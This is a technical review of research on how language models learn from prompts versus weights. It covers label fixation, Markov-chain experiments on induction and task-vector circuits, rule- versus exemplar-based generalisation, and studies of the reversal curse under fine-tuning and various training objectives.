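Identifying a task from its labels can lead a model to the wrong answer. In the preprint *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave eight examples, all labeled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models ranked "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the examples had equal numbers of "cat" and "dog" labels.

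This isn't necessarily a failure to learn, because if every example is labeled "cat", the task could be to say "cat" regardless of the description. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, compared with 0% when all eight were "cat".

Liu then gave each example one of five nonsense labels, such as "foo", "vex" or "orb", regardless of the text. The four models put 42–67% of their probability on these five tokens and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that in-context learning is a form of retrieval, in which the model treats the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers. On this view, the result is inconsistent with the theory that models infer a hidden task from the examples.

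But the examples do contain evidence about the task, since none of their labels is an ordinary word. A model that inferred the task could reasonably predict another nonsense word. The experiment therefore supports the finding that examples help identify the possible answers, but it can't show whether the model retrieves those answers or infers them. The conclusion also can't apply to in-context learning in general, since models can answer "Cairo" when no example has that answer. Models seem to use the labels as a list of possible answers when the examples suggest there are only a few.

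Liu also extracted predictions from the intermediate layers of Llama 3.2 1B. In layers 9 to 11, these favoured "dog" nearly 100% of the time, even when all the labels were "cat". With those labels, the figure fell to 0% by the final layer. The model apparently identified the animal correctly before later layers changed the answer. But accuracy also fell to 49% with balanced labels, so identical labels do not explain all of the decline.

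### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Nobody knows exactly which tasks a language model's training data contained, so it is hard to tell whether the model has learned a task from examples or recognised one it already knew. Gibson, Cui and Reddy avoid this problem in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (preprint, April 2026) by training small transformers on a known number of artificial tasks. Each task is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. A table of transition probabilities defines each chain.

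The researchers drew $K$ such tables at random, each with ten states, and generated all the training sequences from them. The transformer had two layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, and predicted the next state at every position. They then tested it on new sequences from the same $K$ chains and on sequences from chains it had never seen. A model that recognises its training chains should do well only on those chains, while one that learns the transitions from the prompt should do well on both.

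Park and colleagues (2024) described four strategies in this setting, and Gibson and colleagues later reproduced them. A network can calculate its prediction from the prompt alone or use the prompt to identify a stored chain. In either case, it can use how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are two states, $x$ and $y$, and training has stored two chains. Chain A repeats its current state with probability 0.9 and chain B with probability 0.5. The prompt is

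$$x \; x \; y \; y \; y$$

To count transitions, the network looks at what followed $y$ earlier in the prompt. Both times, the next token was $y$, so the estimated probability that $y$ comes next is 1.00. This is a form of inductive copying that averages over all earlier matches. Two observations are too few to justify certainty, but a longer prompt would improve the estimate.

To recall a chain, the network works out which one probably produced the prompt. The four transitions contain three repeats and one change. If both chains are equally likely at the start, the probability of chain A is

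$$\frac{0.9^3 \times 0.1}{0.9^3 \times 0.1 + 0.5^4} = \frac{0.0729}{0.1354} \approx 0.54$$

The probability that $y$ comes next is the average of the two chains' predictions, weighted by how likely each chain is:

$$0.54 \times 0.9 + 0.46 \times 0.5 \approx 0.72$$

The other two strategies ignore the order of the states. Three of the five states are $y$, so counting states gives 0.60. Both chains visit $x$ and $y$ equally often in the long run, so the counts don't distinguish the chains. Recalling a chain from the counts therefore leaves each chain with a probability of 0.5 and gives 0.70.

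| Strategy | Uses from the prompt | Uses from the weights | Probability of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count states | Frequency of each state | No stored chain | 0.60 |
| Count transitions | What followed what | No stored chain | 1.00 |
| Recall a chain from its states | Frequency of each state | Chains A and B | 0.70 |
| Recall a chain from its transitions | What followed what | Chains A and B | 0.72 |

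Recalling a chain works well with short prompts because every transition helps to identify the chain. Suppose a prompt from chain A contains 18 repeats and two changes. The probability of chain A is then above 0.999, and the network predicts a repeat with almost exactly the right probability, 0.9. A network that counts can use only the transitions that began from the current state, about ten of the 20, so its estimate would typically be off by about 0.1.

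On a new chain, recall can fail however long the prompt is. Suppose the prompt is $x\,y\,x\,y\,x\,y$, from a chain that changes state 90% of the time. In this prompt, $x$ has always followed $y$, so counting predicts $x$. Recall is limited to chains A and B. Chain B is almost certainly the better match, so the network gives $x$ a probability of only 0.50, and more evidence of the same kind won't improve the prediction.

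### An induction circuit and a task-vector circuit

The network implements the two transition-based strategies with different circuits. In both, the first attention layer attends to the previous state, so each position has information about a pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer uses these pairs differently in each circuit.

The second layer counts transitions by acting as an induction head that averages over all the earlier matches. Gibson and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. It works for any chain because it estimates the transition probabilities from the prompt.

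To recall a chain, the second layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence instead of looking for matches. The researchers describe this circuit as an encoder, a pool and a decoder. The first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, the second attention layer pools the vectors by averaging them, and the second MLP decodes the average together with the current state $s_n$:

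$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_n$ is the prediction for the next state and $\psi$ is the decoder. The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector because the decoder uses it to identify the chain.

The encoder has to be nonlinear, which is why the circuit needs an MLP before the averaging. If it only added a vector for each pair's earlier state to a vector for its later state, the prompts $x\,x\,y\,y\,y$ and $x\,y\,x\,y\,y$ would have the same average. In both, the earlier states are two $x$'s and two $y$'s, and the later states are one $x$ and three $y$'s. But the first prompt contains three repeats and the second only one, so they are evidence for different chains.

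Patching supports this account. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into a run on a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities. Vectors from the same chain also formed clearer clusters as training went on. Further tests suggested that the vectors represented how probable each stored chain was, rather than the transition frequencies. In the small example, the vector would represent the 0.54 for chain A, and the decoder would supply the 0.9 from memory.

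This resembles the way a task vector in a language model can select the country-to-capital relation while the weights supply "Cairo". But the researchers found the circuit in a two-layer network trained on one kind of task. They suggest larger models might divide the computation similarly between earlier and later layers, but this has yet to be tested.

### How many tasks it takes to learn instead of recall

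Earlier studies linked in-context learning to the diversity of the training tasks. Gibson and colleagues cite, among others, Raventós and colleagues (2023), who studied regression, and Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), who studied how in-context strategies emerge. With Markov chains, diversity is the number $K$, and there seem to be two thresholds.

| Number of training chains | What the network does as training continues |
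|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Counts states, then recalls chains |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Counts states, then counts transitions, and eventually recalls chains |
| Above about 7,000 | Counts states, then counts transitions and continues to do so |

The figures apply to this network and to chains with ten states. In the middle range, the network learns to handle new chains and then loses that ability, as happened with in-context learning on handwritten characters. It shifts from a strategy that works for every chain to recall because recall predicts the training chains better.

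The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops first. The circuit that counts transitions takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while the one that memorises chains takes longer when there are more of them. Once either circuit predicts well, the other receives less of the error signal that would strengthen it. The researchers trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting point. Some networks soon learned to count transitions and others never did, with few cases in between.

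Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing only the induction circuit's training roughly doubled the threshold. If only the network's capacity mattered, the threshold should not have moved, because the network could still represent the same solutions. Giving the second MLP the chain's identity made memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold.

The researchers also worked out how the induction circuit starts to form in a simplified transformer with no MLPs. Averaged over random chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps before. Attending to the previous state therefore helps a little even before the second layer has learned to match anything. When the researchers removed this regularity from the data, attention to the previous state developed more slowly, as their theory predicted. The theory also predicts that for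 a network trained only on its final prediction, the time needed grows with sequence length $N$ as $N/\ln N$. Increasing the length from 256 to 1,024 would make that time about 3.2 times as long.

The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. It is harder to establish because a network that hasn't memorised its chains might still do so later. Gibson and colleagues therefore measured how long transition counting lasted before recall overtook it, and fitted the formula

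$$\Delta\tau \propto \frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^2}$$

where $K_2^*$ is the upper threshold. On this formula, halving the distance to the threshold makes the change take four times as long. The best fit puts $K_2^*$ at about 7,000, while extrapolating the share of chains that networks had memorised gives about 5,000. Both figures are estimates of where memorising would stop altogether, not direct observations of it.

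In a simplified version of the recall circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold about tenfold, while adding one to the encoder hardly changed it. A longer task vector raised the threshold. Identifying the chain therefore seems less difficult than turning that identification into the right transition probabilities.

These results help reconcile two explanations of why diverse data produce in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy emphasised how fast each strategy develops, while other researchers emphasised how much a network can store. In this setting, speed determines which strategy the network learns first, and capacity determines whether it can eventually replace that strategy with memorisation.

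### Does a task vector mean deeper learning?

In the Markov networks, the copying-style circuit learns a new chain from the prompt, while the task vector selects one the network has already memorised, even though copying often seems the more superficial of the two mechanisms in discussions of language models. Finding a task vector in a model is therefore not evidence that the model has learned the task from its examples, because it may only have recognised the task.

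The reversal depends partly on the task. When the task is to estimate a new chain's transition probabilities, the prompt contains all the information needed, so counting and copying are enough. The capitals task requires the model to use what it learned in training, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

Gibson and colleagues also show that a task vector can represent a new task as well as select a memorised one. In the stripped-down circuit, which can't form an induction head, the network learned to handle new chains when it trained on enough different ones and its task vector was large enough. The vector needed roughly one entry per transition probability, or about 100 for ten states. It could then pass the transition frequencies to the decoder, which would use them to compute the prediction without recalling any particular chain. With few training chains, the network memorised them even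 when the vector was large enough to hold all the frequencies. Generalising through a task vector therefore needs enough training diversity, a large enough vector and a capable decoder, which are stricter conditions than an induction head requires.

Some tasks require a model to combine stored knowledge with something new from the prompt. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, trained transformers on sequences that all used the same table of transition probabilities, $\pi$. What varied was how much each of the last $m$ states influenced the next one:

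$$P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \lambda_g\, \pi(y_{t-g}, y_t)$$

The weight $\lambda_g$ is the influence of the state $g$ steps back. The network can store $\pi$, but it has to infer the values of $\lambda_g$ from each prompt because every sequence has new ones.

Suppose $m$ is 2 and, according to the stored table, the next state repeats the earlier state that influences it with probability 0.9. In the prompt $x\,y\,x\,y$, the third state matches the one two steps back but not the one just before it. If both positions were equally likely beforehand to be the source of the influence, the probability that it came from two steps back is $0.9/(0.9+0.1)$, or 0.9. The fourth state gives the same result. The network can therefore give more weight to the state two steps back and predict that $x$ comes next.

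D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that a simplified three-layer transformer without MLPs can make such an estimate by adding up this evidence over the whole prompt and taking one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method. The predictions and attention patterns of transformers they trained from scratch closely matched this construction.

Such a network uses both the stored table and the prompt. It needs the table to interpret the evidence in the prompt, but it doesn't just choose from a list of stored tasks, because the weights can take any values that sum to one. Labelling reviews "foo" and "bar" may combine the two sources in a similar way. Whether that is learning a task or recognising one depends on how much of the task must be new for it to count as learning.

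## Does a model generalise differently from context than from weights?

Suppose a prompt labels a red triangle and a red square "hib" and a blue square "fep", and a model must then label a blue triangle. Rule-based generalisation relies on the fewest features that explain the known cases. Colour alone explains all three labels, so a model that generalises this way will answer "fep". Exemplar-based generalisation compares the new case with the known ones on every feature and gives it the label of the most similar one. The blue triangle shares its colour with the blue square and its shape with the red triangle, so it is as close to a "fep" as to a "hib".

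Suppose a known case counts for 1 if it matches the query completely, and each differing feature divides that by ten. The red triangle and the blue square each count for 0.1, and the red square for 0.01. An exemplar-based model then gives "hib" a probability of 0.11/0.21, or 52%, while a rule-based model always answers "fep".

An attention head could produce the exemplar-based answer by copying. If the head's score for a label rose by 2.3 for each feature the labelled item shared with the query, the head would divide its attention in the same proportions, because $e^{2.3}$ is about 10. It would then copy "hib" and "fep" with almost equal strength.

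But a model could split its answers evenly without copying. The examples fit both the rule "blue things are fep" and the rule "only blue squares are fep". These rules give the blue triangle different labels, so a model that gave weight to both would divide its answers. Copying can also produce the rule-based answer, since a head that compared only colours would find the blue square and copy "fep". Both labels are in the prompt, so, as in the copy-or-compose test, we can't tell from the output whether the model copied.

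### Small transformers and language models

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues used this kind of test to compare generalisation from context with generalisation from weights. They trained 12-layer transformers on artificial items, each made of 64 numbers, with half representing one feature and half the other.

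To test generalisation from weights, they trained networks on three of the four combinations, with fixed labels and irrelevant examples in the context. In all ten training runs, the networks labelled the missing combination according to the rule. To test generalisation from context, they first trained networks to find labels in the prompt, with new labels in every sequence, and then showed them the three combinations as examples. These networks chose each of the two competing labels about equally often, as exemplar-based generalisation predicts. The prompts also contained a third label, so the networks weren't guessing among all the labels.

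The researchers argue that the training for in-context learning favoured neither strategy, because both could solve the task. However, the training might have encouraged networks to compare both features. Each training sequence contained three classes of item, one of which matched the query. Comparing both features always finds the match, but comparing only one can fail if two classes share a value for that feature. If each feature took one of ten values at random, two classes would share a value for a given feature in about 28% of sequences.

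Training can change how a model generalises from context. When Chan and colleagues trained a network on sequences in which only the rule gave the right answer, it applied the rule to new items in the prompt. More layers, attention heads or classes did not have this effect.

They also tested pretrained language models with colours, shapes and nonsense labels. A model might favour colour or shape regardless of the examples, so they included a control prompt with only a red triangle and a blue square, where colour and shape predict the label equally well. In the control, a 70-billion-parameter model classified by colour more often than by shape. Compared with the control, it used colour more often when further examples showed that colour determined the label, and shape more often when they showed that shape did. Its in-context generalisation was therefore partly rule-based. The effect was weaker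 in a model with 7 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

The researchers suggest that language contains many rules that depend on only a few features, and that larger models learn to look for such rules in their prompts. This explanation fits the results, but three model sizes are not much evidence for a trend. The researchers also didn't test how the language models generalised from their weights, which would have required control over the training data. The direct comparison between generalising from context and from weights therefore comes only from the small networks.

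### The same facts in the prompt or in fine-tuning

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared how Google's large language model Gemini 1.5 Flash generalises from context and from weights. They either fine-tuned the model on invented facts or put the facts in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts made the model less accurate. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers.

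| Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities | Name the person who fits a description | Prompt nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons between invented things, each repeated ten times | Reverse the comparison | Prompt somewhat better |
| 69 syllogisms about invented things | Draw the conclusion | Prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
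| 2,200 short documents about 110 categories | Reverse facts, combine them or apply them to a little-known category | Prompt better on reversals and syllogisms, with little gain on little-known categories |

The celebrity test shows the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues had described earlier. A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". For example, it might learn that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* but fail to name her when asked who directed it. The model could answer when the same sentences were in its prompt.

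The near-zero score probably exaggerates how little the fine-tuned model had learned. The model chose between the right name and three wrong ones, so random guessing would have scored 25%. It scored lower because it always preferred names that had followed descriptions in training, which the right name had not. The test therefore measured this strong bias as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

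In the syllogism test, the model might learn that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and then have to choose "all troff are yomp" from six statements. Fine-tuning could have helped through word associations alone, since it links "troff" to "glon" and "glon" to "yomp". These associations don't give the right conclusion for most kinds of syllogism, which might explain why the model did much better with the premises in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

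The category data kept the structure of real knowledge but used invented words, such as "gruds" for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. Fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals here, perhaps because they could use other facts to reach the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds without reversing anything. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) found support for this explanation in transformers trained from scratch on similar data. They did fairly well on reversals when such associations were strong, and worse when the wrong answers had similar associations to the right one.

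Fine-tuning also did better than prompting on some category tests, including syllogisms, when Lampinen and colleagues used a smaller Gemini model with 8 billion parameters. In another experiment, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Putting examples in the prompt worked better when there were only a few, but adding more hardly helped, while fine-tuning improved steadily. The prompt's advantage also depended on familiar words. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model became much worse at using the facts in its prompt.

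### Adding inferences to the training data

Fine-tuning generalised much better when the researchers first used in-context learning to expand the training data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse individual sentences, then gave it the whole dataset and asked it to write out what followed from each document. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences did about as well as putting the original text in the prompt on the celebrity reversals, and better on many of the category tests. The added text contained no independent information, but it stated conclusions that the original had left implicit.

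Splitting the expanded documents into separate sentences helped further. The researchers suggest that a model learns little from a sentence if the preceding text already makes it easy to predict. This is plausible, because a good prediction leaves little error to learn from. Splitting the documents removes the preceding text, so the model can learn more from each sentence.

A follow-up suggests that the added inferences gave the model more answers without teaching it how to infer them. In the preprint *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) again found that Gemini 2.5 Flash generalised better from its prompt than from fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on two sets of category facts but added inferences to only one, the model did no better on the other set than with ordinary fine-tuning. They think much of the earlier gain on reversals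 arose because the added text contained the test facts in the required direction.

### One shared fact or two stored directions

A simplified model shows why training on one direction may not teach the other. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analyses a network that scores a possible next token $y$ after token $x$ with a single matrix:

$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = x^{\top}\,\Theta\, y$$

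If every token has its own separate direction, training on "A is B" mainly raises the entry of $\Theta$ in row A and column B. The reverse question depends on the entry in row B and column A, which this training does not directly raise. The analysis shows that the network can fail to reverse the fact even if it starts out able to reverse others. Larger transformers share information between tokens, so they could in principle avoid the problem.

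Some training objectives let a model learn "B is A" from "A is B". One is masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden tokens from the rest of the sentence. Another keeps ordinary next-token prediction but first shows a copy of the sentence with some words hidden. In an April 2026 preprint, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested whether these objectives produce one representation of a fact or two. Most facts appeared in both directions in training, but the test facts appeared only as "A is B". Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero on the reversed test facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the other objectives.

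| Data | Masked language modelling | Next-token prediction with a masked copy | Either objective if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Invented comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column suggests that the model can reverse the fact only if training sometimes makes it predict A from B, and that seeing the whole sentence isn't enough. The two objectives are harder to compare because the tests on invented comparisons and celebrities used a different model for each, BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion).

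Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared representation by comparing a model's activations when it answered the forward and reverse questions about the same fact. Averaged over 20 facts, these activations were far apart. They then subtracted one from the other and trained a linear classifier to tell this difference from the difference in activations between two separate facts. For models trained with masked copies, the classifier couldn't tell reversals from unrelated facts. For models trained with masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about A. The researchers conclude that the models probably stored the two directions separately.

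The evidence for separate storage is suggestive but indirect. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier could have missed a nonlinear connection. A more basic problem is that the activations were recorded just before the model answered. The answer was B in one direction and A in the other, so the activations could differ even if the model had retrieved both answers from a shared record. A stronger test would change the fact in one direction and check whether the other direction changed too.

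Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* and found that some models do connect the two directions. They trained transformers with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who was whose father or mother, but a model could infer this from other relations. For example, if Ann's husband is Ben and Ben's son is Carl, then Carl's father is Ben.

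All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing ones. The difference depended partly on weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps weights small. With little weight decay, every model failed. With more, some still failed while others reached nearly perfect accuracy. In a successful model, a matrix $M$ for each relation could identify related people from their internal vectors $s$ and $o$:

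$$s^{\top} M\, o = o^{\top} M^{\top} s$$

The score is the same on both sides, so a model can use one matrix for a relation and its transpose for the reverse. When Kim and colleagues edited a fact in a successful model, the reverse and other related facts changed too, but in a model without this structure they didn't.

The successful models had an easier task than naming a celebrity, because family members shared a surname and the training data included every relation for the other 500 families. But the results show that ordinary next-token prediction can lead a model to connect both directions. The two studies may therefore have reached different conclusions because their data and regularisation differed.

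A third approach uses next-token prediction to teach a model to answer some reversed questions without training it on reversed facts. In the preprint *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 100 invented couples, such as "Alice's husband is Bob". They added statements that are true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" rose from near zero to about 50%.

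The added statements require the model to predict "Alice" after a phrase that refers to Bob, which fits the finding that A has to be a prediction target. But predicting "Alice" isn't sufficient, because "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't produce reversals. The answer to "The wife of Alice's husband" is the name after "wife of", so the model also learned to copy that name and sometimes said that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy fell with longer names, from nearly 100% for single-token numbers to about 10% for three-token names.

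### Is fine-tuning a fair test of in-weight learning?

Fine-tuning is only one form of in-weight learning. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini for 200 to 1,000 steps on a small set of facts. Pretraining, by contrast, may present a fact many times, in different wordings and alongside related facts. The reversal curse could therefore have been specific to fine-tuning.

Models trained from scratch can still fail to reverse facts stored in their weights. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on 20,000 facts in the forward direction and on the reversals of all but 200. The networks could recall those 200 facts in the forward direction and could reverse them when they appeared in the prompt, but almost never reversed them from their weights. Training from scratch can sometimes succeed, as it did with the models of Kim and colleagues, so the failure isn't inherent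 in storing facts in weights.

The advantage of the prompt also depends on what the model has to learn. In the preprint *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters strings from artificial languages, each with a grammar that determined which sequences of tokens were valid. They used the same strings for fine-tuning and as examples in the prompt, then tested whether the model assigned higher probabilities to new valid strings than to strings with one error. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

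With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average for each model family was between 0.59 and 0.78. Even with equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning did better in most models. The two methods did about equally well on languages with changed grammar rules, and both did well only if the grammar was very similar to the original.

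These results are consistent with the work on reversals. Fine-tuning on valid strings trains a model to predict which tokens follow which, and the test measures that same knowledge, whereas a reversal test requires the model to state a fact in a form it wasn't trained to produce. Ghosh and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for unequal numbers of examples, too little fine-tuning and scores that mean different things for the two methods. Their own study varied only one fine-tuning setting, the number of passes through the data, so better values for the others might have widened the gap.

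They also found that in-context learning varied more when the same grammar was written in different tokens, and was worst with tokens that the models had rarely seen in pretraining. Niu and colleagues found a similar weakness in copying. Even when a prompt supplies new information, the model has to represent it with vectors stored in its weights during training.

The ability to reason about a prompt also comes from training. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues put the relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. The networks then reversed the held-out facts very well if some of their training sequences had contained a fact together with its reversal. Without such sequences, they reversed only about 12% of the facts, even though they had received relevant documents throughout training. Comparisons of context and weights therefore partly reflect the fact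 that models have practised reasoning from context during training, but not from weights.

A model can also use its in-context skills on facts stored in its weights if it first writes those facts down. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this by rewarding correct answers after written reasoning. On syllogisms, it then did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt, and the skill carried over to facts it hadn't practised reasoning about. To solve a syllogism, the model only needs to recall two facts in their original direction and combine them in its own text.

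Strict reversals, which the model couldn't work out from other facts, remained difficult. To find the person who fits a description, the model has to guess a name, recall that person's description and check whether it matches. Guessing and checking made the model much more accurate than models without written reasoning, but the checks were unreliable, and the model was still far less accurate than when it had the facts in its prompt.
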